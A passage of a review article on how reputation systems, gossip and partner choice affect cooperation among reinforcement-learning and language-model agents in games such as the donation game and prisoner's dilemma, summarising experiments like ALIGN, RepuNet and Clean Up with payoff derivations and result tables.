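# Reputation systems and partner selection among reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

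## What reputation and partner choice are, and how they can make selfish agents cooperate

A reputation system gives an agent information about how a partner has treated others. It can be a numerical score, a public log of moves, or gossip, meaning reports from other agents that may be false. Partner choice is the ability to pick, refuse or leave a partner. People use both when they check a seller's ratings or stop hiring an unreliable builder. Researchers have built both into groups of artificial agents, which are programs that play games, trade or bargain with one another, each for its own gain. Does either one stop these agents from exploiting and coercing each other?

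Biologists and game theorists developed most of the theory behind these experiments before the agents existed. They wanted to explain why people and animals help strangers, and they did much of this work with two small games.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Both games are social dilemmas. Each player gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the others do, though all are better off if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

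| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So a player that cares only about its own payoff always defects, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In other words, a player that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

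These payoffs come from *CoopEval* by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which tests language models in four social dilemmas. When the models played each game once and were told to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Getting current models to cooperate in these games therefore requires adding something to the game.

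In the donation game, a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is greater than c. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. With c = 1 and b = 3, each act of help leaves the pair 2 better off in total and the donor 1 worse off.

If the same two agents keep meeting, an agent that receives help can return the favour later, which is direct reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied the harder case where partners have almost no chance of meeting again. A donor can then hope for a return only from a third party that has seen or heard of the good deed. Cooperating with someone because of how they treated others is called indirect reciprocity.

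### When a good name is worth its price

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, derive how much an agent must care about the future for this to work. Their agents alternate between donor and recipient each round, and no pair ever meets twice. Everybody sees every defection. All agents help until anyone defects, and then never help again.

Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round later is worth now. (A probability γ that play continues for another round has the same effect.) A donor that helps pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again the round after, and so on:

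−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses keeps its c, sets off the general refusal, and earns 0 from then on. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γb − c is zero or more, which gives the condition

γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is one third. At γ = 0.5, helping and being helped over time is worth about 0.67, so a selfish donor helps. At γ = 0.25, it is worth about −0.27, so the donor does better by keeping its unit.

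The threat behind the rule is credible too. Once a defection has made everyone else stop helping, a donor that helped anyway would lower its own payoff by 1 and get nothing back. The agents' strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from the rule at any point in the game, before or after a defection.

The argument depends on publicity. If only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the two never meet again, the donor's choice cannot affect what happens to it later, and Zhu and colleagues prove that defection is then the only equilibrium. When publicity is partial, the condition for cooperation is stricter. Nowak and Sigmund found that the probability q of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed c/b. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, combined this requirement with the one on γ for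 agents that learn from their own experience and arrived at γq > c/b. If agents know a partner's record only half the time, the threshold for γ in the example doubles to two thirds.

Reputation also supports less cooperation in larger groups if the number of onlookers stays the same. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten random onlookers saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. This is because ten onlookers are a smaller fraction of an agent's future partners in a larger group.

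A known last round destroys cooperation even when everyone can see every action. If everyone knows that play stops after round ten, a donor in that round gains nothing from a good reputation, so it refuses to give. A donor in round nine can foresee that refusal whatever it does, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Experimenters who want reputation to be able to sustain cooperation therefore usually leave the number of rounds open. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, continue play after each round with probability 0.8.

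Universal defection is also an equilibrium of the open-ended game, which matters for nearly every experiment in this field. If nobody else helps, a lone helper loses c and gains a reputation that no one will reward. So when the c/b condition holds, cooperation can last once it exists, but a group of agents may never reach it.

### Image scores, and rules that ask whom an agent refused

If agents stop helping everyone after a single defection, one accident permanently ends all help. The natural alternative is to refuse only the defector, which requires a reputation for each individual.

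Nowak and Sigmund proposed the image score. A player starts each generation at zero, gains a point whenever it helps as a donor and loses a point whenever it refuses. Each player has a threshold k and helps recipients whose score is at least k. In a simulated population of 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, those with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, every surviving player had a threshold of zero, so it helped anyone without a negative score. When offspring could occasionally mutate, however, cooperation came and went in endless cycles, because unconditional helpers spread by drift among the discriminating ones and defectors then exploited them.

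Image scoring has a weakness, which is that refusing a known defector lowers the refuser's own score just as refusing an honest partner would. Suppose everyone else follows image scores, and take c = 1 and b = 3 again. An agent that helps loses 1 now and gains 3 next round, whoever the recipient is. If γ is above one third, the agent does better by helping defectors too, and the punishment that sustained cooperation disappears. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, a review of research on humans and other animals, also attribute image scoring's instability to its failure to allow for justified defection. Geng and colleagues find image scoring stable when γq > c/b, but they fixed their agents in advance to refuse anyone with a bad reputation, so the agents could not choose to help defectors.

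The remedy is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Image scoring is a first-order rule, because it depends only on what the donor did. A second-order rule also takes the recipient's reputation into account, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own reputation. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes the four rules that researchers study most. The last column below gives the level of cooperation that Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found near each rule in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They simulated 100 players that copy more successful ones, with a benefit five times the cost and one shared opinion of each player.

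| Rule | Helped a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a good recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Cooperation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 0.24 |

The two rules that excuse refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation perform best. Shunning performs worst because anyone who meets a partner with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

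Stern judging and simple standing both belong to the "leading eight", a set of strategies that each pair a rule for judging with a rule for acting. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) counts 4,096 possible pairs when judgments can depend on both players' reputations. Under each of the leading eight, cooperation survives the arrival of any group that acts differently. Geng and colleagues found that learning agents can sustain all eight if γ > c/b and reputations are almost always visible.

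That ranking depends on everyone sharing the same opinion of each agent. When Pires and colleagues let observers form private opinions that could conflict, the norm nearest to stern judging went from the best result to almost no cooperation, while norms near image scoring held up moderately well. A sophisticated rule needs more information, so there is more that can be wrong. This problem gets worse when agents can lie about one another.

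### What partner choice adds

In indirect reciprocity, a third party gives up c of its own payoff to reward a stranger's good deed, and the theory has to explain why it does so. Roberts and colleagues argue that researchers have often confused this with reputation-based partner choice, in which the onlooker picks the helpful agent because it expects to benefit from the partnership, and so makes no sacrifice. Agents may then compete to look generous, since each has to be more helpful than its rivals for the same partner.

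In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing a partner can make a selfish agent cooperate. Two cooperators that stay together each earn 2 per round. If one defects and its partner leaves at once, the defector earns 3 for that round and then gets its outside option, which is whatever an agent receives after a partnership ends. If only other defectors will partner with it, that is 1 per round. The agent then does at least as well by cooperating when the discount factor γ is at least one half.

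If a defector can always find a trusting new partner, it earns 3 every round, and losing its current partner is no punishment. Partner choice alone therefore deters defection only to the extent that the defector's outside option is poor. A visible record of past behavior is one way to worsen that option, because the next partner can see the record and refuse.

### Two kinds of artificial agent

Researchers have tested these ideas on two very different sorts of program, and results do not carry over freely from one to the other.

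A reinforcement-learning agent learns its behaviour by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the simplest version, Q-learning, the agent keeps a table that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each move, it adjusts the estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the situation it now faces. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) stress in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that a reputation label means nothing to such an agent at first. The labels "good" and "bad" are a 1 and a 0, and the agents have to learn together that they are worth acting on.

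Learning agents often fail to cooperate even when they can see reputations. Anastassacos and colleagues tested ten Q-learning agents in a setting where a central authority assigned reputations by stern judging. The benefit of cooperation was five times the cost, and the discount factor was 0.99, far above the required 0.2. After 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, cooperation was hardly higher than under a useless rule, whereas a model of players that copy one another predicts about 70%. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. The agents had settled on universal defection and ignored reputations. But Geng and colleagues report simulations in which learners that start out always defecting reach each of the leading eight.

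*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why cooperation through reputation is hard to learn. An agent is rewarded for a good deed only after the recipient reports it and the report changes how third parties treat the agent. Standard learning methods could not trace the reward back to the deed. In the paper's tests, these methods produced agents that acted the same way toward everyone, even where the best policy was to discriminate.

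A language-model agent chooses its actions by prompting a large language model, usually with a memory of past events. Researchers typically make it selfish by instruction. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tell each agent in its prompt that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The agent also starts with some sense of what good and bad reputations mean, rather than with meaningless labels of 1 and 0, because the text it was trained on is full of people praising, blaming and gossiping.

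To measure how much of this is already in the models, Pires and colleagues described 43,200 encounters to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all now superseded, and asked whether the donor deserved a good or a bad reputation. All except the small Llama 2 7B generally judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but the models disagreed about refusing them, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Newer models are similarly lenient toward bad players. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged three-player games and only occasionally excused a good player for defecting when exactly one of the other two was bad. According to the theory above, this leniency leaves cooperation exposed to free riders.

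The rewards and the training set-up explain why reinforcement-learning agents come to cooperate through reputation. Language-model agents may cooperate partly because of habits learned from their training text, so an experimenter needs a comparison group without the reputation system to tell how much of the cooperation is due to reputation.

### Exploitation and coercion

One way a selfish agent can gain at a partner's expense is to exploit the partner's trust or cooperation. Zhu and colleagues' donation game includes a greedy agent that always defects and never comments on anyone. Each time a donor helps it before news of its defections spreads, the donor loses c and the greedy agent gains b.

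A coercive strategy wins concessions by threatening to harm the other party or by committing the agent to an extreme demand. Suppose two agents have ten units to divide and get nothing unless they agree. One announces that its owner has programmed it to reject anything below nine. If the other believes this, it accepts one unit because one is better than none, and the first agent gets nine without breaking a promise or abusing trust.

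A public record may hurt the greedy agent, because donors will avoid it, but help the hard bargainer, because a history of walking away from low offers makes its next demand more credible. Similarly, in the game of chicken, other drivers are more likely to swerve for a driver known never to do so. The c/b condition is about withholding help, so it does not settle how reputation affects threats.

Researchers disagree about how much cooperation these mechanisms can produce. Some hold that reputation and gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents, as long as the agents care enough about the future. Others attribute most of the effect to the freedom to choose and leave partners. Sceptics hold that reputation has little effect unless agents can also make enforceable agreements. Some arguments about bargaining and conflict imply that agents benefit from a reputation for toughness,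 in which case a better memory of past conduct could benefit agents that make threats.

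## The view that reputation and gossip sustain cooperation

Researchers who hold this view start from the condition γ ≥ c/b. When it holds, a good reputation brings an agent more in future help than the agent gives up to earn it, so even a selfish agent should want one. The group then needs only a way to tell each agent's future partners how it has behaved, without altruistic agents or an authority to police them. Agents built on language models can do this simply by talking to each other.

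Zhu and colleagues make the most direct case. They ask whether public gossip can sustain cooperation in groups with no altruists and no central record of who did what. They prove that γ ≥ c/b still suffices when only the recipient sees what a donor does, provided that recipients report truthfully and donors refuse to help anyone with a reported defection. In this equilibrium, a recipient gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, because other agents decide whether to help it based on reports about its own conduct. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish which outcome real agents will reach.

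### How agents gossip in ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN, the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. In each encounter, one agent is the actor and another is the witness, who sees what the actor does. All the other agents are the audience, and they learn what the actor did only from a message that the witness posts to a public log. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness.

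Every agent is a language model with two sets of instructions, an action module and a gossip module. In the action module, the model receives the rules, the agent's own past encounters and the whole public log, and is told to cooperate or defect and to justify the choice briefly. In the gossip module, it also learns what the donor has just done and is told to write a public message of fewer than 150 words in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The tone adds a judgment to the fact, and Zhu and colleagues regard a harsh tone as a way to punish without any loss to the sender.

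Each agent also reflects by reviewing its memory and the public log and writing down how it can best serve its own interest. It stores this note for later rounds. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, an agent named John donated to Kate, and Kate posted a message praising his generosity. Any later donor who met John could read the message before deciding whether to help him.

The prompts give the agents a lot of help. They tell donors that the recipient's message will stay on the log permanently and may affect how others treat them. In the main experiments, they also explain how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. So the agents did not have to discover for themselves that reputation might matter, which may partly explain why Tewolde and colleagues found less cooperation in CoopEval.

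### When the models cooperated

In the donation game, nine agents played 36 rounds with one donor per round, so each agent decided four times whether to help. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5, so the threshold for γ was 0.2. Zhu and colleagues usually set γ at 0.99. In the "infinite-horizon" version, they told the agents that play would continue indefinitely but stopped it after round 36. In the finite version, the agents knew in advance which round would be the last.

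They ran each condition five times with each of eight models, all from 2024 or 2025 and now superseded. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the donor helped. The top row shows whether, in theory, selfish agents can sustain cooperation under each condition.

| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation is an equilibrium* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* | *no* |
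| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, but all eight helped in most rounds with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from never helping to always helping. The agents had the same action module and selfish objective in both conditions, so the difference comes from the gossip and the prompt text about it.

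For the models with lower averages, results varied widely between groups running on the same model. The standard error was 24 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is roughly what one would expect if universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria and early events determine which one a group reaches.

The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini are the best evidence that reputation can work through self-interest. Both models cooperated when the theory allows it and almost never otherwise. They stopped cooperating at γ = 0.1, where a benefit of 5 in the next round is worth only 0.5 now, less than the cost of helping. The written justifications fit this pattern. At γ = 0.5, a DeepSeek agent estimated that cooperating was worth about 2, which matches the formula (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) for these payoffs. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent that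 defected at γ = 0.99 overlooked the gossip and argued that cooperation could not be rewarded later in the game.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when they benefit from it. They present this as a correction to earlier work in which models with stronger reasoning were more likely to free-ride in public-goods games. If this conclusion is right, better reasoning should make reputation systems more effective, because agents will be better at recognizing the benefits of a good reputation.

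The pattern is much less clear in the other models, including two of the four that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. Kimi-K2 helped about half the time at γ = 0.1, where helping loses money. Qwen3-235B helped only 36% of the time at γ = 0.5, where helping can be profitable. Llama 4 Maverick helped more at γ = 0.1 than at γ = 0.5, the opposite of what the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini almost always helped once there was gossip, even when it knew which round was last, so its 99% rate is weak evidence about incentives. Something in the gossip prompts or messages made it help whether or not helping was profitable.

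Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the extra help in the prompts. When they removed the advice about equilibria, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated 100% of the time. Cooperation fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 58% for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When they removed the reflection step instead, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating, and the other six models cooperated at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini, the two models that respond most sensibly to incentives, therefore need neither aid, while for the weaker models a change in the prompt can affect cooperation as much as a change in the payoffs.

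### Shunning a greedy agent, and trading in a market

Gossip should also protect a group against an agent that never cooperates. When Zhu and colleagues added their greedy agent, the others helped it less and less as it met more of them and complaints about it accumulated. One recipient running on DeepSeek-V3.1 explained that its harsh message about the greedy agent was meant to deter future defection and so raise its own long-term payoff. Zhu and colleagues also tested ALIGN with lying and colluding agents, but those tests are more relevant to whether gossip can be trusted.

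Because the donation game is very simple, another experiment used a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chooses between high quality, which costs 1 to produce, and low quality, which costs nothing. A buyer can pay 3 for a customised product, pay 1 for a standard one, or refuse to trade. The customised product is the better buy only if its quality is high, so a buyer has to trust the seller before paying more. Buyers post public reviews.

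With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality production from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%, and both sellers and buyers earned more. With o4-mini, sellers already chose high quality 82% of the time without reviews, but reviews raised the share of customised purchases from 27% to 72%. With GPT-4o mini, reviews barely changed total payoffs.

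Results were more mixed in an investment game, where one agent hands over money that triples in value and the other decides how much to return. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70% of its resources with it. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested nothing even with gossip. In a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again went from 0% cooperation without gossip to 100% with it, but Llama 4 Maverick reached only 17% with gossip.

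Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their agents know the payoffs exactly and all read the same public log, while deployed agents would have messier goals, private channels and changing partners. Putting the whole log in every prompt would not work in a large population, although an agent could retrieve only the messages about its current partner. They also accept that ideas learned from training text may account for some of the cooperation. A general habit of being nice cannot explain the results for the six models that never helped without gossip, but praise and criticism might trigger learned habits, as GPT-4o mini's behaviour suggests.

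### RepuNet: private opinions and the freedom to cut ties

In ALIGN the experimenter decides who meets whom. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let reputations influence who meets whom as well. Each agent in their system, RepuNet, decides whom to deal with again using its own opinions of the others rather than a public log.

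An agent in RepuNet holds two kinds of reputation. A peer-reputation is its opinion of another agent, and its self-reputation is its idea of how others see it. Each consists of a description in words and a score from −1 to 1. After every encounter, the agent's language model revises both, taking its earlier views into account, and it sets the scores without a formula. Ren and colleagues included self-reputation so that agents would behave well to keep a good reputation.

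An agent that is pleased or displeased with a partner may then gossip about that partner to a listener it chooses. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much of the gossip it heard earlier seemed unreliable. It then updates its opinion of the partner.

Finally, agents make or cut links. A link from one agent to another means the first is willing to deal with the second in future. An agent can make or cut a link after meeting another agent, and can cut one after hearing negative gossip. It cannot link to an agent it knows only from gossip.

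Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, with no links at the start, in three scenarios:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.
- **Energy saving.** Agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces electricity use at some cost in comfort. They can change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
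- **Investment.** A trustee promises a division of the proceeds, an investor hands over money, and the money doubles. The trustee can then keep the promise or break it.

They then removed parts of the system. The table shows the percentage of agents cooperating, joining the programme or investing successfully, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
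|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Without reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Without either | 9 | 19 | 17 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the RepuNet reputation system also raised cooperation in two other models from 2025, from 10% to 95% for Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, the groups included some unselfish agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as self-interested. The altruists alone cannot account for the result. Even if they always cooperated, an overall rate of 93% means that the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time. Without RepuNet, the overall rate was 9%, so most of the altruists must have been defecting too. But the experiment does not show that RepuNet could start cooperation in a group with no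 altruists, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues left altruists out of ALIGN.

Removing gossip, by contrast, lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, about as much as the results varied between runs. This may be because about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents seldom warned each other about defectors.

Without gossip, an agent in RepuNet forms its opinion of a partner only from its own dealings with that partner. Cooperation based on such opinions is closer to direct reciprocity than to indirect reciprocity, and it still reached 90% in the prisoner's dilemma. RepuNet is therefore good evidence that language-model agents benefit from keeping track of their partners, but weak evidence that they benefit from hearing about strangers. ALIGN is a better test of whether hearing about strangers helps, because its donors never meet the same partner twice.

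The effect of reputation is also hard to separate from that of partner choice in these results, because Ren and colleagues had no condition in which agents kept reputations but could not choose their partners. Agents with high reputations gradually formed dense clusters and cut off those with low ones. Without RepuNet, agents in the investment scenario formed loose groups that fell apart as trustees broke their promises. The self-interested agents may have cooperated to protect their reputations, or the gains may have come mainly from leaving defectors with nobody to exploit.

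### Visible contributions among agents that learn from reward

Anastassacos and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning agents ignored reputations, but that a reputation system can still produce cooperation when combined with intrinsic rewards, which the designer adds to the game's own rewards.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used this combination in Clean Up, a five-player video game. Players earn points by collecting apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and eventually stop growing. Anyone can clean the river, but not while collecting apples, so each player would rather let the others clean it.

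The agents learned from the pixels on their screens and cared about their apples plus an intrinsic reward for reputation:

rᵢ = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group average. The first term penalises an agent for cleaning less than average, and the second for cleaning more. McKee and colleagues drew α from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20, so cleaning one unit less than average lowers the reward by about 2.7, while cleaning one unit more lowers it by only about 0.18.

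They trained 120 agents in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every agent could see how much each member of its group had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, heavy noise corrupted this information. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, present the same experiment with a revised interpretation, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Their averages per group and episode, for the agents and for 120 people who played a version of the game for money, are as follows:

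| | Steps spent cleaning: identifiable | Steps spent cleaning: anonymous | Points: identifiable | Points: anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 422 | 299 | 604 | 339 |
| People | 396 | 337 | 1,227 | 982 |

Making contributions visible raised cleaning by 41% among the agents and by 17% among the people. Both the agents and the people also organised the work better, taking turns at the river. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn because apples soon become scarce after a cleaner leaves the river, a sign to the others that someone else has to go.

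The designers built a concern for reputation into the Clean Up agents. The penalty for cleaning too little applies whether or not other agents treat a free rider differently. In the donation game with γ ≥ c/b, by contrast, a good reputation is valuable only because it brings help from others. The Clean Up result therefore shows what happens when agents care about reputation, but it does not show that selfish learners would come to value a good reputation by themselves.

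Hughes and colleagues found that by the end of training, the reputation penalty was small compared with the reward from apples. They interpret its main effect as pushing agents to try cleaning early on, because the agents might otherwise never discover that cleaning is worthwhile for the group. These results may show how to keep learners from settling on universal defection, as the learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study did.

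According to Hughes and colleagues, the main limitation is that the agents start with a shared norm. The reward defines cleaning the river as the conduct that counts, so the agents never have to agree on what deserves a good reputation. The researchers also do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation for how people behaved.

The human players had no artificial reward for reputation, so their results are a useful check. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. However, players in both conditions could pay to fine one another. A free rider is easier to fine when their colour and cleaning record are on the screen, so fear of fines may account for some of the extra cleaning.

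## The view that choosing partners does the work

Some researchers think partner choice is the main reason selfish agents cooperate, because agents that defect lose their partners. On this view, information about past conduct matters because agents use it to choose partners. RepuNet combined partner choice with reputation.

How much a defector loses depends on how easily it finds its next victim. In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, suppose a defector loses its partner after every round, and its next partner trusts it with probability p. From then on it earns 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2p per round. An agent in a lasting cooperative pair earns 2. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

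γ(1 − p) ≥ 1/2.

When p is 0, this is the threshold of one half from the opening section. At p = 0.25, the agent needs a discount factor of two thirds. Once p reaches one half, no discount factor is high enough, so the freedom to leave doesn't deter anyone.

### Agents that pick whom to play

Most later work with learning agents builds on an experiment in *Understanding The Impact of Partner Choice on Cooperation and Social Norms* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). The experiment used 50 reinforcement-learning agents, each with one policy for choosing a partner and another for playing the prisoner's dilemma. On its turn, an agent saw every other agent's last ten interactions and chose a partner, who could not refuse. The two then saw each other's last ten interactions and played once. Two cooperators earned 3 each, and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one defected, the defector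 earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each agent had five turns per episode, for a total of 250 games. In the comparison group, agents played with random partners.

Partner choice alone did not sustain cooperation in this first version. With or without it, the agents quickly learned to defect, including those that had started out highly cooperative.

The researchers then added a social norm that took 1/35 of a point from a defector for every agent that had cooperated in that episode. With partner choice, agents that were likely to defect were rarely chosen after a few thousand episodes, and by the end of training all 250 games were cooperative. With random partners and the same norm, too few agents cooperated early on for the penalty to matter, and defection became dominant. Even when all 50 agents comply, the penalty is only about 1.4 points, less than the 2 points an agent gains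 by defecting against a cooperator. So the norm could not have made cooperation the better move in a single game. The way other agents responded to defectors presumably provided the remaining incentive to cooperate.

In a second version, published in 2020, Anastassacos and colleagues dropped the norm. The agents now used Q-learning and saw only each potential partner's last move, and the reward for defecting against a cooperator fell from 5 to 4. This time partner choice was enough for agents to learn to cooperate and to play tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move, while random pairing still led to defection. The learning method, the rewards and the information all changed between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't show which change mattered.

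The 2019 version varied the rewards in an easier game, where two agents score only if they pick the same option, A or B. With random partners, the whole population settled on A once the reward was 5 for A and 4 for B. With partner choice, a minority kept playing B among themselves even when its reward was 3, though this minority shrank as the gap in rewards grew. Partner choice therefore sorts agents into compatible groups. This helps in a social dilemma because cooperators can find one another, but it doesn't necessarily lead everyone to the best outcome.

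### How much an agent needs to know

If information matters because it helps agents choose partners, they should need only enough of it to choose well. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* by restricting what agents in the 2020 design could see, while keeping the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1.

| What agents knew about others' last moves | Games in which both cooperated |
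|---|---|
| Only moves made against themselves | under 20% |
| The same, but the chosen agent also learned from the game whom to pick | over 40% |
| Everyone's last move, available with probability 0.3 | about 85% |
| Their own games, plus those they saw as the one random observer of a game | over 90% |

The last row comes from groups of 30 agents. With one observer per game, each agent has, on average, two extra moves to remember per round. Agents with this information chose about 4.3 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 for agents that relied on their own experience. Agents without it kept returning to partners they knew and did badly when those partners changed strategy. In groups of 50, cooperation was about 85% with one observer per game, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

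These results fit the view that information works by guiding partner choice, but they don't isolate that effect. The agents also used the same memory to decide how to play, so a record of defection could lead to retaliation as well as fewer invitations.

Cooperation required retaliation as well as partner choice. Agents that always cooperate attract the most partners, and each extra game with a cooperator earns them another 3 points. But nobody can refuse an invitation, so defectors pick them too and earn 4 points each time. A defector that picks a tit-for-tat player who has seen its last defection earns only 1. In the groups with observers, exploitation and mutual cooperation were about equally common until episode 12,500, and the number of unconditional cooperators declined as defectors found them. Mutual cooperation then rose sharply as tit-for-tat spread, passing 90% after episode 17,000.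 When Leung and colleagues made the agents try random moves more often, more of them became unconditional cooperators and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

### Agents that can only leave

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents only the option to leave a partner, a much weaker form of partner choice than picking anyone in the population. Twenty Q-learning agents played 20 rounds per episode, and an agent earned 5 points each time it defected against a cooperator. Before each round, an agent saw its partner's last move and decided whether to stay. If either agent left, both went into a pool and got a random new partner, with no penalty for leaving.

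Earlier studies had imposed a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which an agent stays with a cooperator and leaves a defector. Here the agents had to discover such a rule themselves, and their training went through four phases:

| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | To defect. They changed partners most of the time. |
| 500 to 3,000 | To leave defectors and stay with cooperators, or to stay with anyone. Most still defected. |
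| 3,000 to 20,000 | To cooperate, either always or by tit-for-tat, as the rules for staying and leaving became dominant. |
| 20,000 to 100,000 | To keep cooperating. Nearly 80% cooperated by the end. |

In longer runs, cooperation settled at around 85%. With random rematching every round, defection took over quickly.

The order of these phases supports the partner-choice view, because the agents learned whom to leave before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat is easier to learn because staying with a cooperator is always good and leaving a defector does the agent no harm. Once enough agents follow the rule, cooperators stay together and earn 60 points per episode, while defectors can no longer exploit the same partner repeatedly, which makes cooperation worth learning. When they imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation grew faster but ended at a similar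 level, above 80%.

Late in training, the remaining defectors made most of the decisions to leave, presumably to find partners that would not retaliate. The option to leave therefore helps defectors too. In the evolutionary simulations in *Repeated Games with Partner Choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), leaving lets a defector escape punishment but also lets its victim get away. Substantially more cooperation evolved with the option to leave than without it.

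Leung and Turrini's agents did have some reputational information. When an agent met a new partner, it saw that partner's last move, made against someone else. This kept p low, because defectors could not hide their last move from new partners.

### Partner choice compared with punishment

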